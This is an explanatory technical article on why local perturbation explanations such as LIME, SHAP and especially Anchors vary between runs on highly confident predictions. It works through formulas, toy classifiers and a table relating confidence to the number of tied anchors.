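# Why explanations of highly confident predictions vary from run to run, and how that variation is measured

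## What is a local perturbation explanation, and when is it unstable?

A local perturbation explanation describes why a machine-learning model made a particular decision. An explanation method produces it by altering the input many times and recording how the model's output changes. The explanation is "local" because it covers a single input, such as one loan application or one review. The method only needs to query the model, so it works on any classifier, even one whose internals nobody can read. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), organisations in lending, healthcare and public services treat such explanations as authoritative and use them to justify outcomes to the people affected, guide human review and demonstrate regulatory compliance.

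Most of these methods choose their alterations at random, so two runs of the same method on the same model and input can return different explanations.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) use the six-word restaurant review "poor drinks, decent food, great service" in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*. A sentiment classifier, which sorts texts into positive and negative, labels this one positive. To choose the label, it computes a score between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the review is positive, and compares that score with a cut-off, commonly 0.5.

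Confidence is the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicts. A review with a score of 0.97 is classified as positive with confidence 0.97, and a review with a score of 0.03 is classified as negative with the same confidence. The label discards most of this information, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both produce "positive". If removing a word lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.60, the label doesn't change, so a method that records only labels misses a large effect that a method that records scores would detect.

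### Removing words and querying the model again

The simplest way to test whether "great" mattered to the review's score is to delete it and see whether the score falls a long way. But deleting words one at a time misses combinations such as "not bad", where the two words together express praise that neither expresses alone. A method therefore has to remove several words at once, in many different combinations. A computer can try all 64 combinations of kept and removed words in a six-word review, but a hundred-word review has about 10³⁰, so the methods try a random selection. Each altered copy of the text is called a perturbed sample.

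An explanation always depends on the method used to "remove" words. Common implementations overwrite a word with a placeholder token such as "UNK", which yields strings like "poor UNK UNK UNK great UNK". Critics object that no customer writes this way, and that a classifier's behaviour on such strings may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real reviews. The alternative is to substitute another word of the same grammatical type. Swapping "great" for "amazing" will hardly change the score, so Lopardo and colleagues substitute words of the opposite sentiment.

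What the reader finally sees depends on what the method does with the recorded outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which returns a weight for each word. LIME generates perturbed samples, collects the classifier's score for each, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which words are present. Samples close to the original text count for more in the fit. In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

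$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's score for a perturbed sample, $z'$ lists the words still present in it, and $\pi(z)$ shrinks as the sample moves away from the original. At most $K$ words may have a nonzero weight, so that a person can take in the result. A positive weight on "great" means that its presence tends to raise the score near this review. Ribeiro and colleagues showed what this is good for with a classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was right on 94% of unseen posts, yet for one of them LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion.

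SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, also returns one number per feature, a feature being a word or, in a loan application, an entry such as income. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine adding the features one by one and noting how much each addition changes the score. The change depends on the order, so SHAP averages it over all orders:

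$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $v(S)$ is the average score when only the features in $S$ keep their values, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. Suppose a classifier scores an empty text at 0.5, "not" at 0.3, "bad" at 0.1 and "not bad" at 0.9. Adding "not" changes the score by −0.2 if it comes first and by +0.8 if it comes after "bad", so its value is the average, 0.3. Likewise, "bad" has a value of 0.1, and the two values sum to 0.4, the difference between the scores of the full text and the empty one. With thirty features, however, the formula sums over more than 500 million subsets for each feature, so for an arbitrary model practical versions of SHAP estimate the average from a sample.

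Anchors returns a set of words without weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a condition that is sufficient for the label with high probability. If the anchor's words are kept and others are removed at random, the predicted class almost always stays the same. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is "not" together with "bad". An anchor's precision is the share of perturbed samples containing it that keep the original class. Anchors accepts a set if its estimated precision is at least 1 − ε, which is 0.95 here because the tolerance ε is 0.05. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) gives a longer example, a positive review that calls the menu and the food great, the service not bad and the prices fine. Anchors selects "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with an estimated precision of 0.97. The test uses only labels, so a perturbed copy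 that stays positive counts the same whether its score is 0.95 or 0.55.

### Words that keep a label and words whose removal changes it

Reading an anchor as the list of words that made the difference confuses two kinds of set. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) illustrates this with a toy classifier that outputs "positive" when a text contains both "not" and "bad", or both "very" and "good", and "negative" otherwise. It classifies "The food is very good and the service not bad" as positive, and the sentence contains both pairs.

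The pair "not" and "bad" is sufficient because the label stays positive as long as both words remain, whatever else is deleted. But deleting the pair doesn't change the label, because "very" and "good" are still there. Changing the label requires breaking both pairs, for example by deleting "bad" and "good". Those two words form a removal set, but they are not sufficient, because the label is negative when only they remain.

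*Sufficient* and *removal* correspond to formal notions with several names in the literature. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines a local sufficient reason as a set of features that, once fixed, preserves the prediction whatever values the remaining features take, and a contrastive reason as a set that changes the prediction when altered. Anchors weakens the first definition from "whatever values" to "in at least 95% of random cases". *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses scores instead of labels. It calls a set sufficient if keeping it holds the average score near the original, and necessary if removing it moves the average score to what the model outputs with no information about the input. It notes that a sufficient set can fail to be necessary whenever important features lie outside it, as with "not" and "bad" in the toy sentence. It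 also cites a result by Ignatiev and colleagues for classifiers expressible in formal logic: each minimal removal set is a minimal selection that includes at least one feature from every minimal sufficient set, and vice versa. In the toy sentence, for example, "bad" and "good" take one word from each pair.

Some methods look for removal sets directly. FRED, which Lopardo and colleagues illustrate with the six-word review, searches for the smallest set of words whose removal lowers the average score by a chosen proportion, 15% by default. FRED and Anchors could highlight entirely different words in the same review without either being wrong.

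### Three things that go by the name of instability

Researchers apply the words "unstable" and "not robust" to explanations in at least three situations, and what a changed explanation means differs between them.

One source of instability is a small change in the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this instability by searching near an input for the point that maximises the ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input. In one case, they altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that a person could barely tell. The classifier still output "bull mastiff", with probability 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, but a heat map of the important pixels looked very different. They acknowledge that it is debatable whether the explanation method is at fault, since the model may rely on different pixels in the two pictures.

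Explanations can also change when developers retrain a model with a different random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) or with updated data, even if the new model agrees with the old one on almost every label. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that on average 40–60% of the most important units in an interpretation changed when only the seed did. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that for any binary classifier there is another with identical labels whose gradients, which many explanations rely on, are arbitrarily different everywhere except close to the decision boundary. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) traces part of the effect to training choices, and recommends smoother activation functions and stronger weight decay. Here too, the change in explanation may be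 correct, because the model has changed.

The remaining situation, and the one considered here, is rerunning the method on the same model and input. Run-to-run stability is how similar the explanations from these repeated runs are. Because the model behaves the same way in every run, any difference between the explanations comes from the method.

Reruns, input changes and retraining are easy to confuse in practice. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design because it generates a new set of perturbed samples at every call, but the paper's list of ways to test robustness covers changes to the input, the model and the method's settings, not plain reruns. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added slight noise to images of handwritten digits, LIME's explanations changed considerably, but unless the random seed stayed the same, some of that change would probably have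 appeared without the noise. Hwang and colleagues separate reruns from retraining by using one seed for training the model and another for the explanation method, and varying one while they hold the other fixed.

### Where the randomness enters, and why one run conceals it

The most obvious source of instability is the sampling of perturbations. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several inputs, recording the top features each time. The same three words came up in every run for one newsgroup post about cryptography, but on artificial data with eight features, different runs picked different features for the same data point. Gruber, in *LIME and Sampling*, illustrates how this happens. LIME fits a straight line to a wavy curve from a handful of random points, and a new sample of points gives a line with a different slope.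 With many more points, the two lines nearly coincide. In SHAP, the sample usually includes background examples, whose values stand in for the features the method treats as absent.

Anchors also estimates precision from random samples, and it can't check every subset of words, because a twenty-word review has more than a million. It builds candidate sets word by word and keeps only the most promising ones, so chance variation in early samples can determine which sets it ever examines.

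Explanations can also vary because of ties, in which several valid explanations (those that pass the method's own acceptance test) score equally on its objective. For the toy classifier and the sentence about very good food and service that is not bad, Anchors has two shortest valid explanations, "not" with "bad" and "very" with "good", both with a precision of exactly 1. Single words are much less precise. If one of these four is kept and every other word has an even chance of removal, the label stays the same 62.5% of the time. Lopardo and colleagues analyse an idealised version of Anchors that checks every subset and breaks any remaining tie uniformly at random. This randomness differs from sampling noise because the tie remains even when every precision is known exactly. SHAP values, by contrast, are unique once the model, the input and the background distribution are fixed, so their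 variation between runs is estimation error that more computation can reduce.

A person who receives one explanation cannot tell whether another run would give a different one. Hwang and colleagues describe an applicant, Alice, whom a credit-risk classifier refuses a loan with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranks the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the loan duration as the top three features. Another run, with the same model and application, ranks her savings, checking account and credit history as the top three. Either list would look complete to her, but each would suggest different steps before she applies again. The precision reported with an anchor does not reveal this variation either, because it describes only the set of conditions shown, not how many other sets would have met the precision threshold. Fixing the random seed makes every run return the same explanation,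 but only because it repeats the same random draws.

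## How does Anchors choose the words it shows?

Among the sets of words that pass its 95% test, Anchors looks for the shortest.

### Precision, coverage and length

In symbols, with $\xi$ for the original text and $f$ for the classifier's label, the precision of a set of words $A$ is

$$\mathrm{Prec}(A)=P\bigl(f(x)=f(\xi)\bigr),$$

where $x$ is a random perturbed sample containing $A$. The whole text has precision 1, because no words remain to remove, so at least one set always qualifies. But highlighting an entire review explains nothing, and the method needs a second criterion for choosing among the sets that pass.

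In the 2018 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues use coverage for this purpose, defining it as the probability that a perturbed sample contains all the anchor's words when none of them is held fixed. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo and colleagues instead define coverage as the share of real texts in a dataset that contain the anchor. In their example, the anchor "great", "not", "bad" and "fine" has a coverage of 0.12, so 12% of the restaurant reviews contain all four words.

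The default code maximises neither quantity. Coverage over documents can be expensive to compute, and often nobody has a suitable collection of documents at hand when a prediction needs explaining. Shorter sets tend to have higher coverage, so the code solves a simpler problem:

$$\text{minimise } |A| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Prec}(A)\ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

Short anchors also take less effort to understand. Under the default sampling, each unprotected word survives with probability 1/2, so any set of $k$ words survives intact in a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the samples. Length is therefore an exact substitute for coverage as defined in 2018, and all two-word anchors have the same coverage under that definition.

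### How the code makes perturbed samples

To estimate the precision of a candidate set, the code makes $n$ copies of the text. In each copy, it replaces each word outside the set with "UNK" with probability 1/2, independently of the other words and copies. Alibi, an open-source library maintained by Seldon that builds on the original code, uses the same procedure.

Proposition 1 in *A Sea of Words* shows that this amounts to tossing a fair coin for every word in every copy. If the code removes a word from $\ell$ of the $n$ copies, any given copy loses it with probability $\ell/n$. Since $\ell$ averages $n/2$, the overall probability is 1/2. A similar calculation shows that two given copies both lose the word with probability 1/4, as with separate coin tosses.

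So a hundred-word review typically loses about fifty words, which is a large change for a method meant to describe the classifier's behaviour near one input. The 2018 paper describes a gentler approach, which replaces a word with another of the same grammatical type and prefers words of similar meaning. Lopardo and colleagues point out that the official release doesn't offer this option, although it can use the language model BERT to fill the gaps. They analyse the "UNK" version because they expect most people to keep the defaults, and report that their results still hold with BERT.

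Anchors tosses a coin for each occurrence of a word separately, whereas LIME removes all occurrences of a word together. As a result, Anchors can leave out a repeated word even when the classifier needs it. Take a classifier that outputs "positive" whenever a review contains both "very" and "good". If "very" occurs four times, at least one copy remains with probability $1-2^{-4}\approx 0.94$, which is below the threshold, so the anchor must include "very". With a fifth occurrence the probability rises to about 0.97, and "good" alone is enough. When Lopardo and colleagues ran Anchors 100 times on each version of such a review, "very" mostly disappeared from the anchor once it occurred five times.

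### Growing a set and deciding where to spend queries

Because there are too many sets of words to check, Anchors builds them up one word at a time. It starts with the empty set, tries adding each word, estimates the precision of the resulting one-word sets and keeps the best. Then it tries adding each remaining word to those. The simplest version keeps only the single best set at each length, so it can't undo an early mistake. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used a beam search, which keeps several sets at each length, ten in their experiments. For a twenty-word review, this means comparing 20 single words and then at most 190 pairs.

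Drawing the same number of samples for every candidate would waste queries. Suppose that after 100 samples each, "great" has preserved the label 96 times, "good" 94 times and "food" 60 times. More samples for "food" would add little, while "great" and "good" are still hard to separate. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who wants to find the best-paying slot machine in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate set corresponds to a machine, and a pull generates and classifies one perturbed sample that contains the set. The reward is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 otherwise.

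Anchors uses a bandit procedure called KL-LUCB, which Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan published in 2013. It maintains a range of plausible precisions for each candidate, and the range narrows as samples accumulate. To keep ten candidates, for example, the procedure provisionally selects the ten with the highest estimates. It then finds the selected candidate with the lowest lower limit and the excluded candidate with the highest upper limit. These two are the most likely to be in the wrong group, so it draws new samples for both, updates the ranges and repeats. It stops when the excluded candidate's upper limit exceeds the selected candidate's lower limit by no more than a set margin.

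Ribeiro and colleagues set this margin to 0.1 and the permitted probability of error to 0.05. With 95% probability, the least precise candidate that the search keeps is at most 0.1 less precise than the least precise of the true best ten. (The 2018 paper also writes ε for this margin, but it is separate from the tolerance of 0.05 on an anchor's precision.) This margin is wide compared with a threshold of 0.95. The search could keep either of two candidates with precisions of 0.90 and 0.99, even though only the second is a valid anchor. Before accepting a set, the search draws more samples until it is confident that the set's precision is above or below the threshold, but only for sets that survived the comparison. The 2018 paper leaves for future work how sensitive the results are to these settings.

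In the toy sentence about very good food and service that is not bad, chance affects which words Anchors shows. The four decisive words, "very", "good", "not" and "bad", each have a precision of 0.625, and the other six each have 0.4375. A search that keeps one candidate at a time must pick one of the four, and sampling noise determines which. If it picks "very", adding "good" raises the precision to 1, while adding "not" raises it only to 0.75, so the search returns "very" and "good". If it picks "bad" first, it returns "not" and "bad". A search that keeps ten candidates finds both pairs, and must then choose between two anchors with equal length, precision and coverage.

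### When no word is needed

Sometimes the label stays the same under random deletion so reliably that the empty set passes the test, most often when the classifier is very confident. The pseudocode in the 2018 paper checks only sets of at least one word, but the code in Seldon's Alibi library tests the empty set before it starts the search. It draws 100 perturbed samples with no protected words and calculates a lower limit for the precision. If the limit is above the threshold, the code returns an empty list of words and marks the search as successful. An empty list means that no particular word has to stay for the label to hold.

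This test is itself random. With a threshold of 0.95 and the search function's default error probability of 0.05, the lower limit clears the threshold only if all 100 samples keep the label. If the empty set's true precision is 0.98, this happens with probability $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. Roughly one run in eight then returns an empty anchor, and the others search for words. The original program may treat borderline cases differently, since someone asked on its GitHub *Issues* page in August 2022 for a justification of a change in how it calculates these limits.

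The runs that do go on to search have little to guide them. Half of the samples drawn with no protected words happen to contain a given word $w$, so the empty set's precision is the average of two numbers, the precision of $\{w\}$ and the share of samples without $w$ that keep the label. The second number can't exceed 1, which gives

$$\mathrm{Prec}(\{w\})\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{Prec}(\varnothing)-1 .$$

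If the empty set has a precision of 0.98, each word in the text, taken alone, has a precision of at least 0.96, so "The" and "great" are both valid anchors. Lopardo and colleagues define an anchor as a non-empty set, so their analysis never returns the empty set and would return one of these words instead.

### The exhaustive version and the step the code leaves out

The growing, pruning and adaptive sampling make the real algorithm hard to analyse mathematically. The idealised version that Lopardo and colleagues study instead narrows down the full list of non-empty sets in three steps:

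1. Keep the sets whose precision is at least 1 − ε.
2. Of those, keep the shortest.
3. Of the shortest, keep the most precise.

If more than one set remains, the procedure draws one uniformly at random. The procedure is called exhaustive Anchors when it uses true precisions and empirical Anchors when it uses estimates from samples.

The toy sentence has ten words, so it has 1,023 non-empty sets of words. Of these, 448 contain at least one complete pair and have a precision of 1, while no other set exceeds 0.75. The second step reduces the 448 sets to the two pairs. The third step can't distinguish between them, so each appears in half of all runs.

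In other texts, the third step affects the result. Suppose three single words pass the threshold, with precisions of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.955. Exhaustive Anchors always returns the word with precision 0.99. The official implementation omits the third step, so it can return any of the three. Lopardo and colleagues describe this as a random selection among the qualifying sets.

The 2018 pseudocode does not explicitly choose an anchor at random. It replaces its current best anchor only when it finds another valid one with higher coverage. Under the default sampling, sets of equal length have equal coverage, so the choice among them depends on errors in the coverage estimates or on the order in which the program examines the sets. Alibi's text explainer by default carries only one candidate forward and stops at the first valid anchor, so its choice depends on noise in the precision estimates. There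 is no reason to expect either method to return each valid anchor equally often, as the uniform draw in the idealised version would. Repeating the procedure in Alibi may not reveal the variation, because the explainer's random seed is 0 unless the user changes it, according to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text module*.

Lopardo and colleagues found that the default implementation tends to return anchors with high precision even without the third step, and that its output is very similar to that of empirical Anchors. This is plausible because the search ranks candidates by estimated precision as it builds them, which partly makes up for the missing step. The ranking is approximate, though, and is least reliable when several candidates have nearly the same precision. Lopardo and colleagues also prove that exhaustive Anchors never selects a word that the classifier ignores, since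 dropping the word would leave a shorter set with the same precision. The default implementation has no such guarantee and can highlight a word that has no effect on the classifier.

### When estimated precision gives the same answer as true precision

Two further results in *A Sea of Words* establish when sampling noise is harmless, at least for the exhaustive version. Proposition 2 compares two ways of scoring the sets, such as true precision $p$ and estimated precision $q$. Let $A^\star$ be the anchor that the procedure selects using $p$, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between $p$ and $q$ on any set. The procedure also selects $A^\star$ using $q$, with a tolerance of $\varepsilon-\delta$ instead of $\varepsilon$, provided that

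$$p(A^\star)\ge 1-\frac{\varepsilon}{4},\qquad p(A)\le 1-\frac{3\varepsilon}{4}\ \text{ for every other shortest valid } A,\qquad \delta<\frac{\varepsilon}{4}.$$

With the default tolerance of 0.05, the proposition requires the selected anchor to have a precision of at least 0.9875, every rival of the same length to have a precision of at most 0.9625, and every estimate to be off by less than 0.0125. The proposition works because errors that small can't reverse the order of two anchors whose precisions differ by at least 0.025, even if the selected anchor's estimate is too low and a rival's is too high. Lopardo and colleagues note that this gap is necessary, though the selected anchor's high precision strictly isn't. The tolerance has to shrink because a shorter set with a true precision just under 0.95 could otherwise pass by chance and replace the correct anchor.

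Proposition 3 gives the number of samples that makes the estimates good enough. For a text of $b$ words and $n$ perturbed samples per set, all the estimates are within $\delta$ of the true precisions with probability at least

$$1-2^{\,b+1}e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

The exponential factor bounds the chance of a large error for one set, and the power of two accounts for the number of sets in the text. For a twenty-word review, $\delta=0.0125$ and a 95% guarantee, the formula requires about 56,000 samples for each of more than a million sets. The bound is conservative, and far fewer samples would often be enough. Even so, the procedure it covers is impractical for a text of ordinary length. Neither proposition covers the search that the software uses instead, which can discard the best anchor before examining it.

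A large enough sample will distinguish a precision of 0.98 from one of 0.97. But Proposition 2 requires a gap between the true precisions, and the two pairs in the toy sentence have equal true precisions, so a larger sample can't meet that requirement.

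## Why does high confidence leave many equally valid explanations?

The two pairs in the toy sentence tie because the toy rule treats them alike. Trained classifiers rarely have such symmetry, yet Anchors often finds many sets of equal length that pass its test. Lopardo and colleagues attribute this to high confidence, because changing a confident prediction requires removing many words.

### From a large margin to a random pick

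Many classifiers add up the evidence in a text into a raw score, which can be any number, and then convert that score into a probability. A raw score of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and the distance from zero is the margin. Suppose a logistic classifier gives a review a margin of 6, or a confidence of 0.998, and no word contributes more than 1 to that margin. Removing fewer than six words then cannot change the label, and removing six can change it only if each contributes the full 1.

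Random deletion removes far more than six words from a long review, but it does so regardless of their effect, so it takes out about half the evidence for the label and about half the evidence against it. If the remaining evidence is comfortably enough to support the label, nearly every perturbed sample keeps it, whichever words the anchor protects. Almost any set of words then has a precision near 1 and passes a threshold of 0.95. The shortest sets that pass contain a single word, and there may be as many of them as there are words in the review. The default code has no step that selects the most precise one, so in effect it picks at random.

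The reasoning that gave a lower bound on the precision of single words also gives one for longer sets:

$$\mathrm{Prec}(A)\ \ge\ 1-2^{|A|}\bigl(1-\mathrm{Prec}(\varnothing)\bigr).$$

If the empty set has a precision of 0.99, each word alone has a precision of at least 0.98, and each pair of words has at least 0.96. A hundred-word review therefore has a hundred valid one-word anchors.

### The precision of an anchor for a linear classifier

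For linear classifiers, Lopardo and colleagues derive a formula that shows how the margin enters. Each occurrence of word $j$ adds $\lambda_j v_j$ to the raw score. The coefficient $\lambda_j$ comes from training, and $v_j$ is the inverse document frequency, which gives rare words more weight. In a collection of 1,000 texts, a word that occurs in only one of them has $v_j\approx 7.2$, and a word that occurs in a hundred has $v_j\approx 3.3$. If word $j$ occurs $m_j$ times, the full text has the raw score

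$$\gamma=\lambda_0+\sum_j \lambda_j v_j m_j ,$$

where the intercept $\lambda_0$ is the score of an empty text. The label is positive if $\gamma>0$, and a logistic classifier's confidence in a positive label is $\sigma(\gamma)=1/(1+e^{-\gamma})$.

Now let the anchor $A$ protect $a_j$ of the $m_j$ occurrences. Each of the others survives with probability 1/2, so a perturbed sample contains word $j$ on average $(m_j+a_j)/2$ times, with a variance of $(m_j-a_j)/4$. The sample's score is a sum of many independent terms, so it roughly follows a bell curve. The precision is the part of that curve above zero, which gives Proposition 6 of *A Sea of Words*:

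$$\mathrm{Prec}(A)\approx 1-\Phi\bigl(L(A)\bigr),\qquad L(A)=\frac{-\lambda_0-\frac12\sum_j\lambda_j v_j(m_j+a_j)}{\sqrt{\frac14\sum_j\lambda_j^2v_j^2(m_j-a_j)}} .$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The numerator is the average perturbed score with its sign reversed, where $-\lambda_0$ is the evidence needed for a positive label and the sum is the average evidence left after perturbation. Protecting one occurrence of a word raises the average score by half of that word's contribution. The denominator is the standard deviation of the perturbed score, to which protected words add nothing because they don't vary. $L(A)$ is therefore the number of standard deviations between the average perturbed score and the cut-off, and it is negative when the average is on the positive side. A precision of 0.95 corresponds to $L(A)\approx-1.64$.

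If a classifier has an intercept of −1.1 and each word in a text contributes 0.2, a ten-word text gets a confidence of 0.71, and the formula puts the empty set's precision at 0.38. With twenty words, the confidence is 0.95 and the precision is 0.98. With forty, the confidence is 0.999 and the precision is above 0.99999. The average surviving evidence grows in proportion to the number of words, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so a long text with a lot of mild evidence ends up many standard deviations from the cut-off.

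The proved error bound is weak. For a text with $d$ distinct words it is at least $7.15/\sqrt d$, which exceeds 1 unless the text has more than about fifty distinct words. But Lopardo and colleagues simulated random weights and found that the formula fits very well even for short texts. For twenty words, for example, the exact precision is 0.979 and the formula gives 0.978.

Proposition 7 uses the approximation to work out which words Anchors should choose. If the exhaustive version ranks sets by $1-\Phi(L(A))$, it includes only words that support the label. It starts with the word that has the largest $\lambda_jv_j$, takes all occurrences of that word before moving to the next, and stops when the set reaches the threshold. Heavier words come first because they raise the average score more and remove more of the variation. The proposition requires $\lambda_0>-\gamma/2$, which means that if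 an empty text falls short of the cut-off, the full text must clear it by more than twice the shortfall.

This ranking is sensible, but it relies on a bell curve, which never has all of its area on one side of the cut-off. True precisions, however, can equal exactly 1 for several sets, and then precision no longer ranks the words.

### One text at three levels of confidence

Consider a text of twelve different words. Five have weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the other seven have a weight of 0. The label is positive if the surviving weights add up to more than $t$. All twelve words together have a weight of 15, and the classifier's confidence is $\sigma(0.2\times(15-t))$. Raising $t$ lowers the confidence without changing any word's influence. (Lopardo and colleagues made the same change to trained classifiers by shifting the intercept, and the anchors grew longer as the prediction became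 harder.)

The table gives the shortest valid anchors at the default tolerance of 0.05. The overlap column shows the expected Jaccard similarity between two anchors when independent runs each pick one of these uniformly at random. Jaccard similarity is the number of words the two anchors share divided by the number of distinct words that occur in either. The last column counts the smallest sets of words whose removal changes the label.

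| $t$ | Confidence | Precision of the empty set | Shortest valid anchors | Expected overlap | Smallest removal sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 31/32 ≈ 0.97 | 12 of one word | 0.08 | 1 of five words |
| 4.5 | 0.89 | 25/32 ≈ 0.78 | 1 of one word | 1 | 2 of three words |
| 9.5 | 0.75 | 10/32 ≈ 0.31 | 4 of three words | 0.59 | 6 of two words |

At $t=0.5$, the label changes only if all five weighted words disappear, which happens in one sample out of 32. Protecting any weighted word makes that impossible, so each has a precision of 1. Protecting a word with no weight leaves the precision at 31/32, the same as for the empty set. That is also above 0.95, so all twelve words are valid anchors. Two anchors picked at random are the same word with probability 1/12 and otherwise don't overlap.

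The real search is less random than a uniform draw because it tends to rank the five weighted words higher. If it always identified them, the expected overlap would be 1/5. But it can miss them, because its margin of 0.1 for comparing candidates is wider than the true difference here, about 0.03. In Seldon's code, about 4% of runs would return no words, because all 100 of their preliminary samples would keep the label.

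At $t=4.5$, the weight-5 word is enough by itself. The weight-4 word is enough only if at least one of the other four weighted words also survives. This fails in one sample out of 16, so the weight-4 word's precision is 0.9375, just below the 0.95 threshold. The formula for linear classifiers gives 0.978 for the weight-5 word and 0.945 for the weight-4 word. By either calculation, the weight-5 word is the only valid anchor, though the weight-4 word would also qualify if the tolerance were 0.07 instead of 0.05.

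At $t=9.5$, no pair of words passes. The best pair, with weights 5 and 4, has a precision of 0.875. Four sets of three words, with weights {5, 4, 3}, {5, 4, 2}, {5, 4, 1} and {5, 3, 2}, have a precision of exactly 1, so choosing the most precise set still leaves a four-way tie. Two sets picked at random from these four are identical a quarter of the time, and when they differ, they usually share two words. A search that keeps only one candidate at each length would usually keep the pair {5, 4} and miss {5, 3, 2}, which raises the expected overlap from 0.59 to about 0.67. According to Seldon's *Frequently Asked Questions*, long anchors like these are normal for inputs near the decision boundary, because small changes can push the prediction into another class.

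As confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.89 to 0.75, the expected overlap rises from 0.08 to 1, then drops to 0.59. The most confident version is by far the least stable, but stability does not always increase as confidence falls.

### Why confidence alone doesn't determine the number of ties

One reason is that rescaling the raw score changes the confidence but not the anchors. Doubling every weight and the intercept doubles both the numerator and the denominator of $L(A)$, so every precision stays the same. If the 0.2 in the twelve-word example becomes 0.4, the three confidences rise to 0.997, 0.985 and 0.90, but the anchors and overlaps in the table don't change. A confidence of 0.90 in one classifier may thus correspond to 0.75 in another. The anchors depend on the margin relative to the evidence that random deletion can remove.

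The other reason is combinatorial. Suppose a text has ten equally important words and a classifier outputs "positive" if at least $k$ of them are present, so that a lower $k$ means a larger margin. If $k=10$, the full text only just qualifies, and the only sufficient set is all ten words. If $k=5$, any five words guarantee the label, which gives 252 sets. Anchors, with its tolerance of 0.05, would accept any four, which gives 210. If $k=1$, any single word is enough, which gives ten sets. The number of tied sets therefore rises with the margin and then falls, while the overlap between them only falls. Two random sets of four words usually share one or two words, but two random single words match only one time in ten.

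### Sufficient sets and removal sets

In the twelve-word example, the more confident prediction has fewer removal sets of the smallest possible size. At $t=0.5$, the only smallest set whose removal changes the label consists of all five weighted words, while at $t=9.5$ there are six such sets, each a pair of words.

A count of all 4,096 sets of words shows why. Take any set and delete everything else. Either the label stays positive, in which case the set is sufficient, or it changes, in which case the deleted words form a removal set. Every sufficient set therefore means one removal set fewer. At $t=0.5$, there are 3,968 sufficient sets and 128 removal sets. At $t=4.5$ the numbers are 3,200 and 896, and at $t=9.5$ they are 1,280 and 2,816. (This holds for any classifier in which adding a word never turns a positive label negative. "Sufficient" here means a precision of exactly 1.)

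Most of these sets contain words they don't need. A set is minimal if dropping any word from it destroys its effect. The minimal sets obey the "hitting-set" duality already mentioned. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues derived this duality from Reiter's 1980s work on fault diagnosis.

If removing a set $R$ changes the label, $R$ must contain a word from every sufficient set. Otherwise, some sufficient set $S$ would remain whole after the removal and guarantee the old label. Conversely, if $R$ contains a word from every sufficient set, no sufficient set remains whole after the removal, so nothing guarantees the label any more.

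Duality links the two collections, but they can differ in size. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) gives an example with two of each: the sufficient sets are features {1, 2} and {3}, and the removal sets are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. In an example from *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the only sufficient set is {2, 3}, but there are two removal sets because changing either feature alone is enough to change the prediction. The twelve-word text at $t=0.5$ has the opposite imbalance, with five one-word sufficient sets and a single removal set that has to include all five words.

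The twelve-word text has five minimal sufficient sets at each of the three thresholds, while the number of minimal removal sets rises from one to three to seven as confidence falls. At $t=0.5$, all five sufficient sets have one word. At $t=4.5$, one has one word and four have two. At $t=9.5$, four have three words and one has four. Anchors searches for the shortest sufficient sets, which *Unifying Formal Explanations* calls cardinally minimal to distinguish them from sets that merely contain nothing superfluous. A tie arises only when several sets share the shortest length, so a text can have many minimal sufficient sets and still have a unique shortest anchor.

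The duality can also be used to list all the alternatives instead of returning one. Ignatiev and colleagues present what they describe as the first algorithm to enumerate minimal sufficient sets, but it needs a logical description of the classifier. According to *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), exact methods are practical for decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers but are still hard to scale to neural networks.

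None of this holds for sets that are sufficient in only 95% of cases. At $t=0.5$, a word with no weight is a valid anchor, but it shares no words with the removal set of five weighted words. Adding words to an anchor can also lower its precision, as happens when the search protects a word that counts against the label, whereas a strictly sufficient set stays sufficient when words are added. *Unifying Formal Explanations* cites a proof that this difference makes it NP-hard, even for a decision tree, to find a set that passes a probability threshold and contains no smaller passing set.

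### A lenient threshold and redundant evidence

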